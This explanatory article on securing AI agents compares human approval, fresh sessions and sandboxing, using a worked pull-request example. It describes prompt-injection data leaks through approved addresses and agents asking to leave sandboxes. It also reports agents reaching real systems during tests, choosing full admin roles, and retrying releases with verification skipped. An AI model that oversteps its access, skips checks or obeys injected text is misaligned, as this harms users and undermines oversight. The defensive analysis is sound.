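Discarding the copy an agent worked on undoes damage to files, but not a leak or a sent message. The owner can replace a leaked password, though an attacker may already have used it. Once a customer's medical history has leaked, nobody can make it private again.

Zhuang and colleagues report that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or changes to programs running outside the workspace. Its file snapshots also don't restore empty folders or most file permissions. If the workspace itself is a repository, AgentRewind restores the files but not the history of saved changes. This affected only two of their 82 tasks, but users who rely on rollback should test that it restores what they care about.

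Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop its effects. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and that revoking a credential may leave work running. Someone responding to a suspected leak has to end the task and revoke the credential, then find out whether data got out.

An operator can hold some outside actions before they happen, keeping an email as a draft or a payment as an unsent instruction. This works when the agent doesn't need a response to continue. It can finish a report while an email awaits approval, but it can't compare a supplier's prices if the email asking for them hasn't been sent. In that case, the operator has to allow the contact, limit what the agent can reveal in it, or stop the task there.

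### When to isolate and what to do at the boundary

Many harnesses use light isolation by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off, and on a user's own machine the operating system limits what it can touch, typically to the current workspace. A trigger is more useful for deciding when an agent needs stronger isolation.

The need for isolation is clearest with unknown code, because the harness can't determine what a program will do from the command that starts it. A stranger's tests, for example, should run in a container or virtual machine with no credentials and, if possible, no network connection. The agent should open untrusted web pages in a browser that isn't logged in to any accounts, during a session without private files.

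Unattended work is another reason to isolate an agent, since nobody is there to notice a mistake. Anthropic tells users who skip permission prompts to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. Restricting only its shell commands isn't enough, because its other tools can still reach the host. When auto mode checks the agent's actions, Anthropic recommends isolating unattended runs as extra protection but doesn't require it.

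In the earlier cost calculation, isolation lowers L, the loss from an unwanted action, for every action in the environment. If the environment contains only copies and no credentials, L might fall from $20,000 to $200, where a prompt in the starting case was no longer worth its cost. The harness can then let those actions run and prompt only for actions that would reach outside the environment.

Sometimes a legitimate task needs something outside the isolated environment. For example, if a pull request's tests need sample data from an unfamiliar site, the harness can give the agent narrow access, ask a person or stop the task.

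Narrow permissions are best for needs the operator can predict. NVIDIA suggests a fixed list of exceptions, such as permission to read the one key a particular function requires. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes rules that let specific commands run outside Codex's sandbox, so the user doesn't have to grant full access. OpenAI's own rules, for example, allow a command that views pull requests without allowing the same program to change them.

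Asking a person works well when an agent needs access that nobody predicted. In Zed, the agent states what access it wants and why, and any access granted is temporary. Some access isn't available even on request, such as permission to write to the folder that holds a repository's hooks. Zed also checks that an approved folder still leads to the same place when the command starts, and refuses to run the command if it doesn't.

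A request to leave the sandbox deserves more suspicion than a request for access to one site. When a command fails because of Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user has to approve this under the normal permission rules, but a tired user may approve far more access than the task needs. An administrator can turn this option off.

Codex can also send requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a second agent instead of a person. If the second agent refuses, the first must find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In tests reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection attacks that tried to run code or take data. It reviews only requests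 to cross the boundary, so it can't catch harm an agent does inside the sandbox.

The agent also has to recognize when the sandbox has blocked it. When Cursor first tested its sandbox, agents often retried the same blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the error messages to include the restriction and sometimes a suggestion to request more access. Haugland reports that agents recovered much better afterwards, but gives no failure rate before or after the change.

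### Fewer prompts, more configuration

Three companies have published figures on how much sandboxing reduces interruptions:

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompts in internal use of Claude Code, October 2025 | 84% fewer |
| Cursor | How often agents stopped, February 2026 | 40% less often with a sandbox |
| OpenAI | An illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, April 2026 | 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox |

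At Anthropic's rate, a sandbox would reduce the prompts in a session from 100 to 16. With the short descriptions from Hossain and colleagues' trial, the user would spend about four minutes answering them instead of 27. She would also avoid the worst of the approval fatigue. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and the 16 remaining prompts would mostly concern actions the sandbox couldn't contain.

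The percentages aren't directly comparable. An agent may stop for reasons other than a permission prompt, and many of the 9,280 actions in OpenAI's snapshot may not have triggered a prompt in any harness. All three companies measured their own products, and neither Anthropic nor Cursor describes how it chose the sessions it compared. The figures are good evidence that sandboxing removes many interruptions, but they only weakly indicate which product removes more.

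OpenAI's snapshot gives the most detail about what happens when an action needs to cross the sandbox boundary. The other 720 actions did, and each would have interrupted a user who approved such actions by hand. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. The sandbox and the reviewer together therefore reduced 720 interruptions to three, although Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the work and the settings.

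The same snapshot gives a rough estimate of how often a strict sandbox would block an agent. If 7.2% of actions need to cross the sandbox boundary, an agent that takes 50 actions will need to cross it between three and four times on average. A sandbox that gives the agent no way to request more access would therefore obstruct a lot of ordinary work.

Someone also has to set up the sandbox and configure its exceptions. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own settings. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands, so the user may have to let it run outside. On Linux, the user has to install extra packages before using the sandbox, and some versions of Ubuntu also need a security profile.

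Isolation can add little delay while the agent works. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports on healthcare agents that ran in containers with gVisor. Opening a network connection took about 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads had roughly 20% to 40% overhead, which hardly affected those agents because they spent most of their time waiting for the model. That overhead would matter more to a coding agent building a large program, since a build can spend much of its time reading files.

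These drawbacks discourage people from using sandboxes. *SideKernel* reports anecdotally that most users of coding agents don't run one. Cursor says a third of requests on supported systems run in its sandbox, even though it was designed to need little attention. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users gave Codex full access or wrote rules that let far too many commands run outside the sandbox. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Making a sandbox somewhat less strict will usually protect people better if it keeps them from turning it off.

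A sandbox can also be missing without the user noticing. If its sandbox for shell commands can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed. An operator who depends on isolation should change that setting so the commands fail instead.

### What gets out anyway

Data can leave an isolated environment through an approved connection. In Cowork, the virtual machine had to contact Anthropic's service to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files through that service to an attacker's account. The network filter checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

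Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use everything the service behind it can do. For example, a code host lets a program download packages, but it also lets anyone with an account upload files. The operator of the pull request sandbox might therefore download the packages the project needs first, then run the tests with the network off. If the tests need a live service, the operator can provide an imitation of it inside the sandbox, using invented data.

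A sandbox doesn't stop the company that runs the model from seeing the files the agent reads. Any credentials placed inside are available to every program that can read them, including tests written by a stranger. Giving credentials few permissions limits the damage those programs can do, so a key that can release software shouldn't be in the sandbox just because a later step will need it.

Isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies often use security software to watch for suspicious programs on employees' computers, but that software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which helps with investigations but doesn't replace live monitoring.

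Isolation can fail, especially in the parts a company has written for its own product. Anthropic says that standard virtual machine software and gVisor proved dependable across its products, but that its own network filter failed. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic reviewed its tests for misconfigured sandboxes and added the monitoring classifier described earlier.

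Finally, the work leaves the sandbox when the user accepts it. A hostile test can do little while it runs in isolation, but the same pull request may add a build script that runs when a developer next opens or builds the project on her own machine. Zed warns that its sandbox can't prevent this, because the developer starts the program herself. Anthropic tells users to review every writable path after an unattended run. The owner should first read any changes to build scripts, hooks and settings in the stranger's pull request, and build the project only in isolation until someone has reviewed them.

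## Using the three paths together

Most risky work needs more than one path. For example, a sandbox can limit the damage from running a stranger's tests, but someone still has to decide whether the code may leave it, and the session that releases the code shouldn't be the one that read the stranger's comments. How much each path helps depends on why the agent proposed the dangerous step.

### Four causes and three paths

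| Cause | Human review | Fresh session | Isolated environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager agent | Stops a step the user can see she never wanted. Misses one that looks like ordinary problem-solving. | Drops the dead end that led to the workaround. The same goal and obstacle may produce it again. | Keeps unneeded credentials and systems out of reach. The agent can still damage what is inside. |
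| Honest mistake | Stops it if the reviewer knows the target better than the agent does. Misses it if she shares the false belief. | Drops a false belief from earlier in the session. A vague request can lead to the same error. | The mistake damages a copy. An error in the finished work remains if someone accepts it. |
| Prompt injection | Stops a visible theft, such as an upload to a stranger. Misses harm inside a program that the command runs. | Removes the hostile text. The text returns if the old session saved it or the new one reopens the page. | Keeps secrets in and attackers out. The text can still distort the agent's conclusions. |
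| Misaligned model | Stops a plainly harmful step whatever the motive. Misses harm spread over steps that each look fine. | Removes a plan held in the context. The same model then starts again. | Limits the harm whatever the motive. A capable model may find a gap in the boundary. |

These twelve entries are inferred from how each path works, not taken from a single experiment that compared them all. Isolation helps in every row because its limits apply regardless of why the agent acts. A fresh session helps most against prompt injection, because the harness can leave the text that caused the problem out of the new session.

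Human review can stop an action that the agent is technically able to take. In one case at Anthropic, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A sandbox would have helped little, because the task was to change a real account. Auto mode caught the mismatch between the role and the request, and an attentive person could have done the same.

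### The pull request, step by step

The agent in UT Austin's pull request exercise has to read untrusted text, so the advice in the slides is to remove its access to secrets or to the network. The solution here removes both while the agent reads the code, and only a session that has never read the code can use the deploy credential.

The project's maintainer first moves the credential out of the repository and replaces it. The harness copies the pull request into a disposable virtual machine, adds the packages the project already uses, and turns off the network. The agent then reads the code and runs both the contributor's tests and those from the last approved version, because a contributor could otherwise get a pull request to pass by deleting the tests it would have failed.

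The agent also needs package documentation. It shouldn't fetch the pages itself, because it could leak private code in the web addresses it requests. Instead, the harness downloads the pages from a fixed list of sites and puts them in the sandbox as files. If the pull request adds an unfamiliar package, the harness reports this to the maintainer and downloads nothing, since the stranger may have written both the package and its documentation.

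When the review ends, the harness closes the session and discards the virtual machine. A fresh session receives the verdict and test counts in the narrow format described earlier.

Before the merge, the harness prompts the maintainer, who reads the changed files. In projects where a merge automatically starts the release, the prompt has to include that fact. UT Austin asks students to write the sentence they would require at this point. One version is "Merge version 8c41 of pull request 47 into the main branch and release it to the live site, once, before 3 p.m. today."

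UT Austin's standing policy would also have the agent ask before posting a comment on the pull request. Here the harness saves the comments as a draft, and the maintainer can post them when she makes her decision, without a separate prompt.

Finally, the fresh session calls a single release tool, and the harness attaches the credential outside the session. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a release command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped verification. The maintainer's sentence doesn't cover a retry like that, so the harness would stop it and ask her again.

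| Step | Trigger | Remaining risk | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in isolation | A stranger wrote the code | The code can fake test results or exploit a flaw in the sandbox | Setting up the environment; tests that need a live service fail |
| Fetch documentation | The agent needs something from outside | A page may contain text that sways the verdict | New packages wait for her decision |
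| Start a fresh session | The next step needs the credential, and the context holds a stranger's text | The verdict may be wrong | More tokens, and a new session that can't explain the verdict |
| Ask before the merge | The code will reach other people | She may miss malicious code | The time it takes to read the changes |
| Release | The maintainer has approved this exact action | Harmful code that she approved now runs live | Nothing, unless a check fails and she has to decide again |

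The maintainer can use the expected-cost rule to estimate how long to spend reading. With the earlier illustrative figures of a 2% chance of harm, a $20,000 loss and a reviewer who catches half of the bad cases, her review avoids an expected loss of $200. If she catches only 13.6%, it avoids $54. Either amount justifies spending ten minutes reading the merge carefully, though nobody would spend that long on each of the dozens of tool calls in the review.

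### Changing one fact

If a trusted colleague wrote the pull request, the maintainer can relax most of these precautions. The agent can run the tests in its ordinary sandbox, with access to package sites, and the session that reviewed the code can also prepare the release. Meta's Rule of Two permits that combination when all the inputs are trustworthy. The project's usual peer review can serve as the human approval. The tests still shouldn't have the deploy credential, because they don't need it and an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account. If the agent opens an outside web page during the review, its context then contains a stranger's text, so a fresh session should prepare the release.

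Waiting for review costs more when a fix is urgent. Suppose the live site is down, each minute loses $100, and the stranger's pull request seems to repair it. A review that avoids an expected loss of $200 is then worth only two minutes of delay. But instead of releasing unread code, the maintainer can usually restore the last working version to end the outage, then review the patch at normal speed.

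If no earlier version works, she can skip the documentation and run only the tests for the broken part while she reads the patch. Keeping the credential away from the stranger's code takes almost no time once the setup exists, so she has no reason to drop that precaution. The claim that the fix is urgent should also come from her or her own monitoring, since anyone can write "urgent" in a title.

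When no human reviewer is awake, the tests and the automated review can still run, because they affect only an isolated copy. The harness saves the verdict and holds the merge until morning. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro uses a similar arrangement for research agents, which run overnight in auto mode and leave finished pull requests for people to review.

The maintainer shouldn't approve the release at bedtime on condition that the tests pass, because the stranger wrote some of the tests and the stranger's code runs alongside the others. But she can approve a step that limits damage, such as restoring the last working version if the site fails. OpenAI also recommends that automated responses to an incident take only containment steps that people have approved and set limits on beforehand.

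The choice changes most when there is no test copy of the system. Caldwell and colleagues point out that security testers often work on clients' private systems that nobody can reproduce, so isolation isn't practical. If the pull request's tests can run only against a live payment service, the maintainer has to decide before the tests run as well as before the merge. She could read the test code or replace it with her own, then let it use one limited account for a few minutes. Someone would have to watch each run, since a mistake could affect customers. If the author is unknown, she could reasonably refuse to run the tests and ask for ones that work with an imitation of the service.

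### How one path changes another

Isolation reduces the number of prompts a reviewer sees and raises the share that should be refused. Suppose 100 prompts include one dangerous action, and a sandbox removes 84 of the harmless ones, in line with the reduction Anthropic reported. The dangerous prompt is then one in 16 instead of one in 100. This may help people pay attention, though the testers' catch rate was low even early in a session.

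A sandbox could also make people less careful. Anthropic says a tight boundary allows users to relax their oversight, which is sound for actions inside it. But users who get used to the sandbox may assume every step runs inside it and approve one that doesn't, so the approval prompt should clearly show where the step will run.

Restarting a session should cancel the permissions from the old one. The user clicked "allow" for a particular task, and the new session may have a different one. If a hostile page led the old session to ask for broad access, keeping that access would preserve part of the attack. OpenAI recommends granting permissions that expire when the task ends, and reassessing the task after someone approves a step across a boundary.

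A restart should keep the user's restrictions but cancel the permissions she gave. This complicates the advice to copy her messages word for word, because one of them may contain an old "yes, go ahead." The harness should therefore record approvals separately, tie each to a specific action, and never treat a "yes" in the copied text as permission. Anthropic found that even its classifier sometimes treated approval of a similar earlier action as consent to a new one. The user will have to answer some questions twice, but the harness can list the expired permissions together and let her renew those she still wants.

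Human reviewers depend on the other paths for facts. Suppose a comment in the pull request has hijacked the reviewing agent, which reports, "Fixes a typo in the documentation; all tests pass." The maintainer has little reason to refuse, even though the harness might have recorded seven changed files, one of them a build script, and two deleted tests. The approval page should use the harness's records, as the gateway described earlier builds its page from the stored call.

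The release session should treat the verdict with the same caution. Anthropic warns that attackers gain another way in if a system trusts a helper agent's answer more than raw tool results because the answer came from inside the system. A verdict of "accept" should therefore allow the harness to ask for approval, but never replace that approval.

Even a report written for people can reach another agent. After an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt, staff shared the prompt in the company's internal chat. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read that chat, so the team added a distinctive marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the text. In the pull request case, a maintainer who pastes the hostile comment into the project's bug tracker could expose every agent that reads the tracker to it.

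### Should prompts or isolation do the work?

UT Austin's slides on agent permissions separate what an agent can access from when it must ask permission. They list as a misunderstanding the idea that asking more often makes the user safer. People disagree about how much to rely on each control, though nobody in the dispute wants to remove either completely. Some think limits on access should prevent most of the harm, while others insist that a consequential action outside the sandbox always needs a separate decision, usually by a person.

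The case for isolation starts from the claim that people don't read approval prompts. The evidence for this is strong when the prompts are routine, and the industry is already moving away from routine prompts. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans. Defenders of human approval can reply that the evidence about routine prompts doesn't apply to a maintainer who gets one request a day about her own live site.

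The next claim is that a model can't take over the reading, because it will also miss some attacks. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) argued that using AI to detect prompt injection isn't a useful defence unless it is completely reliable. Persistence helps attackers. According to Anthropic, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one outside benchmark, but attackers who made 100 attempts, adapting to earlier failures, succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

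Willison's standard is too strict, though. A check that stops most attacks still prevents losses, and Cowork's leak through an approved address showed that sandboxes fail too. Isolation's advantage is that the owner can list what is inside the sandbox and work out the worst case if the model is fooled, which she can't do from a detection rate.

Willison also holds that owners should assume anyone who gets text into an agent's context controls what it does next. If so, the owner can rely only on limits to the agent's access. In August 2026 Willison wrote that he wanted to find a productive way to run agents without any data or tools that could cause harm. His assumption is sensible to design around, but it works best for tasks that don't need such access. In one of his examples, an agent in a fresh container spent 40 minutes getting a text-recognition model to run while he had breakfast, and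 needed only three further prompts. An agent that pays invoices or releases software needs access that could cause harm.

Supporters of approval argue that it has to come before any action whose outside effects can't be undone, and supporters of isolation can accept this. Supporters of approval add that access limits don't separate right payments from wrong ones. OpenAI wants an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Fixed limits on amounts and recipients catch predictable errors without interrupting anyone, and supporters of isolation can argue that they catch most errors. But the invoice agent's subscription renewal would have passed such limits and still committed the company to a contract.

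The weakest claim in the case for human review is that a person must always make the decision. UT Austin's rule is that an agent must always ask before taking outward, irreversible actions. That rule brings back approval fatigue if a customer service agent sends 300 emails a day. OpenAI's wording is more flexible, because a policy decision can sometimes replace an approval. For the emails, a person could approve the template, the permitted recipients and a daily limit, and then review only the messages that fall outside them.

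Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how often people catch a dangerous action when requests are rare, well explained and about their own systems, which the tester study didn't measure. Researchers could measure this by slipping a harmful change into the merge requests that real maintainers receive and blocking the merge if they approve it. If the maintainers caught about half, asking before a release would be clearly worthwhile. If they caught about 14%, approval would mainly provide a record of who agreed, and the owner would do better to limit what an agent can release. Until someone runs that test, owners should rely mainly on isolation because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Human approval is still worthwhile for outside actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo.

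### What agent projects combine

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, September 2026) reported which controls 157 open-source agent projects contained, based on their documentation, code, settings and tests as of May 2026. Each project had at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub.

In 148 of the projects, the agent could run commands. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, 103 had sandboxing and 98 had permission rules. The paper doesn't report how many had both approval and sandboxing, but the totals imply between 92 and 103, which means that between 34 and 45 had approval without a sandbox.

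The approval figure probably overstates how common human review is. Dai and colleagues put authentication in the same category, so a project could qualify by requiring a program to present a token before using a sensitive function. Fresh sessions aren't among the controls they counted, so the study can't show how many projects combine all three paths.

Controls often covered one route to an action but not another. In 123 projects, the researchers identified an action that the agent's interactive mode checks but that might be reachable another way, such as through an automatic mode or a setup hook. They describe these as situations to review, not confirmed flaws. Tests for attacks were much rarer than the controls. Although 95 projects had some security tests, only eight tested for prompt injection or similar attacks. The researchers saw a way for untrusted text to influence a later action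 in 45 projects, and 44 of those had no such test.

The counts record whether a project includes a control, not whether it works or users turn it on. They also leave out protections that a hosting company adds outside the code. Popular open-source projects may differ from commercial products, and coding and browser agents are overrepresented. The researchers used language models to help summarise the material and checked the results by hand, but they didn't measure agreement between reviewers while developing the categories. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, though the shortage of tests for attacks is too large to explain that way.

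Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects, so that the same limit applies on every route. They also recommend giving each powerful route a test that fails if someone removes the control. For the pull request, the maintainer could submit a harmless change whose test file tries to contact an outside address, and treat a successful connection as a failure.
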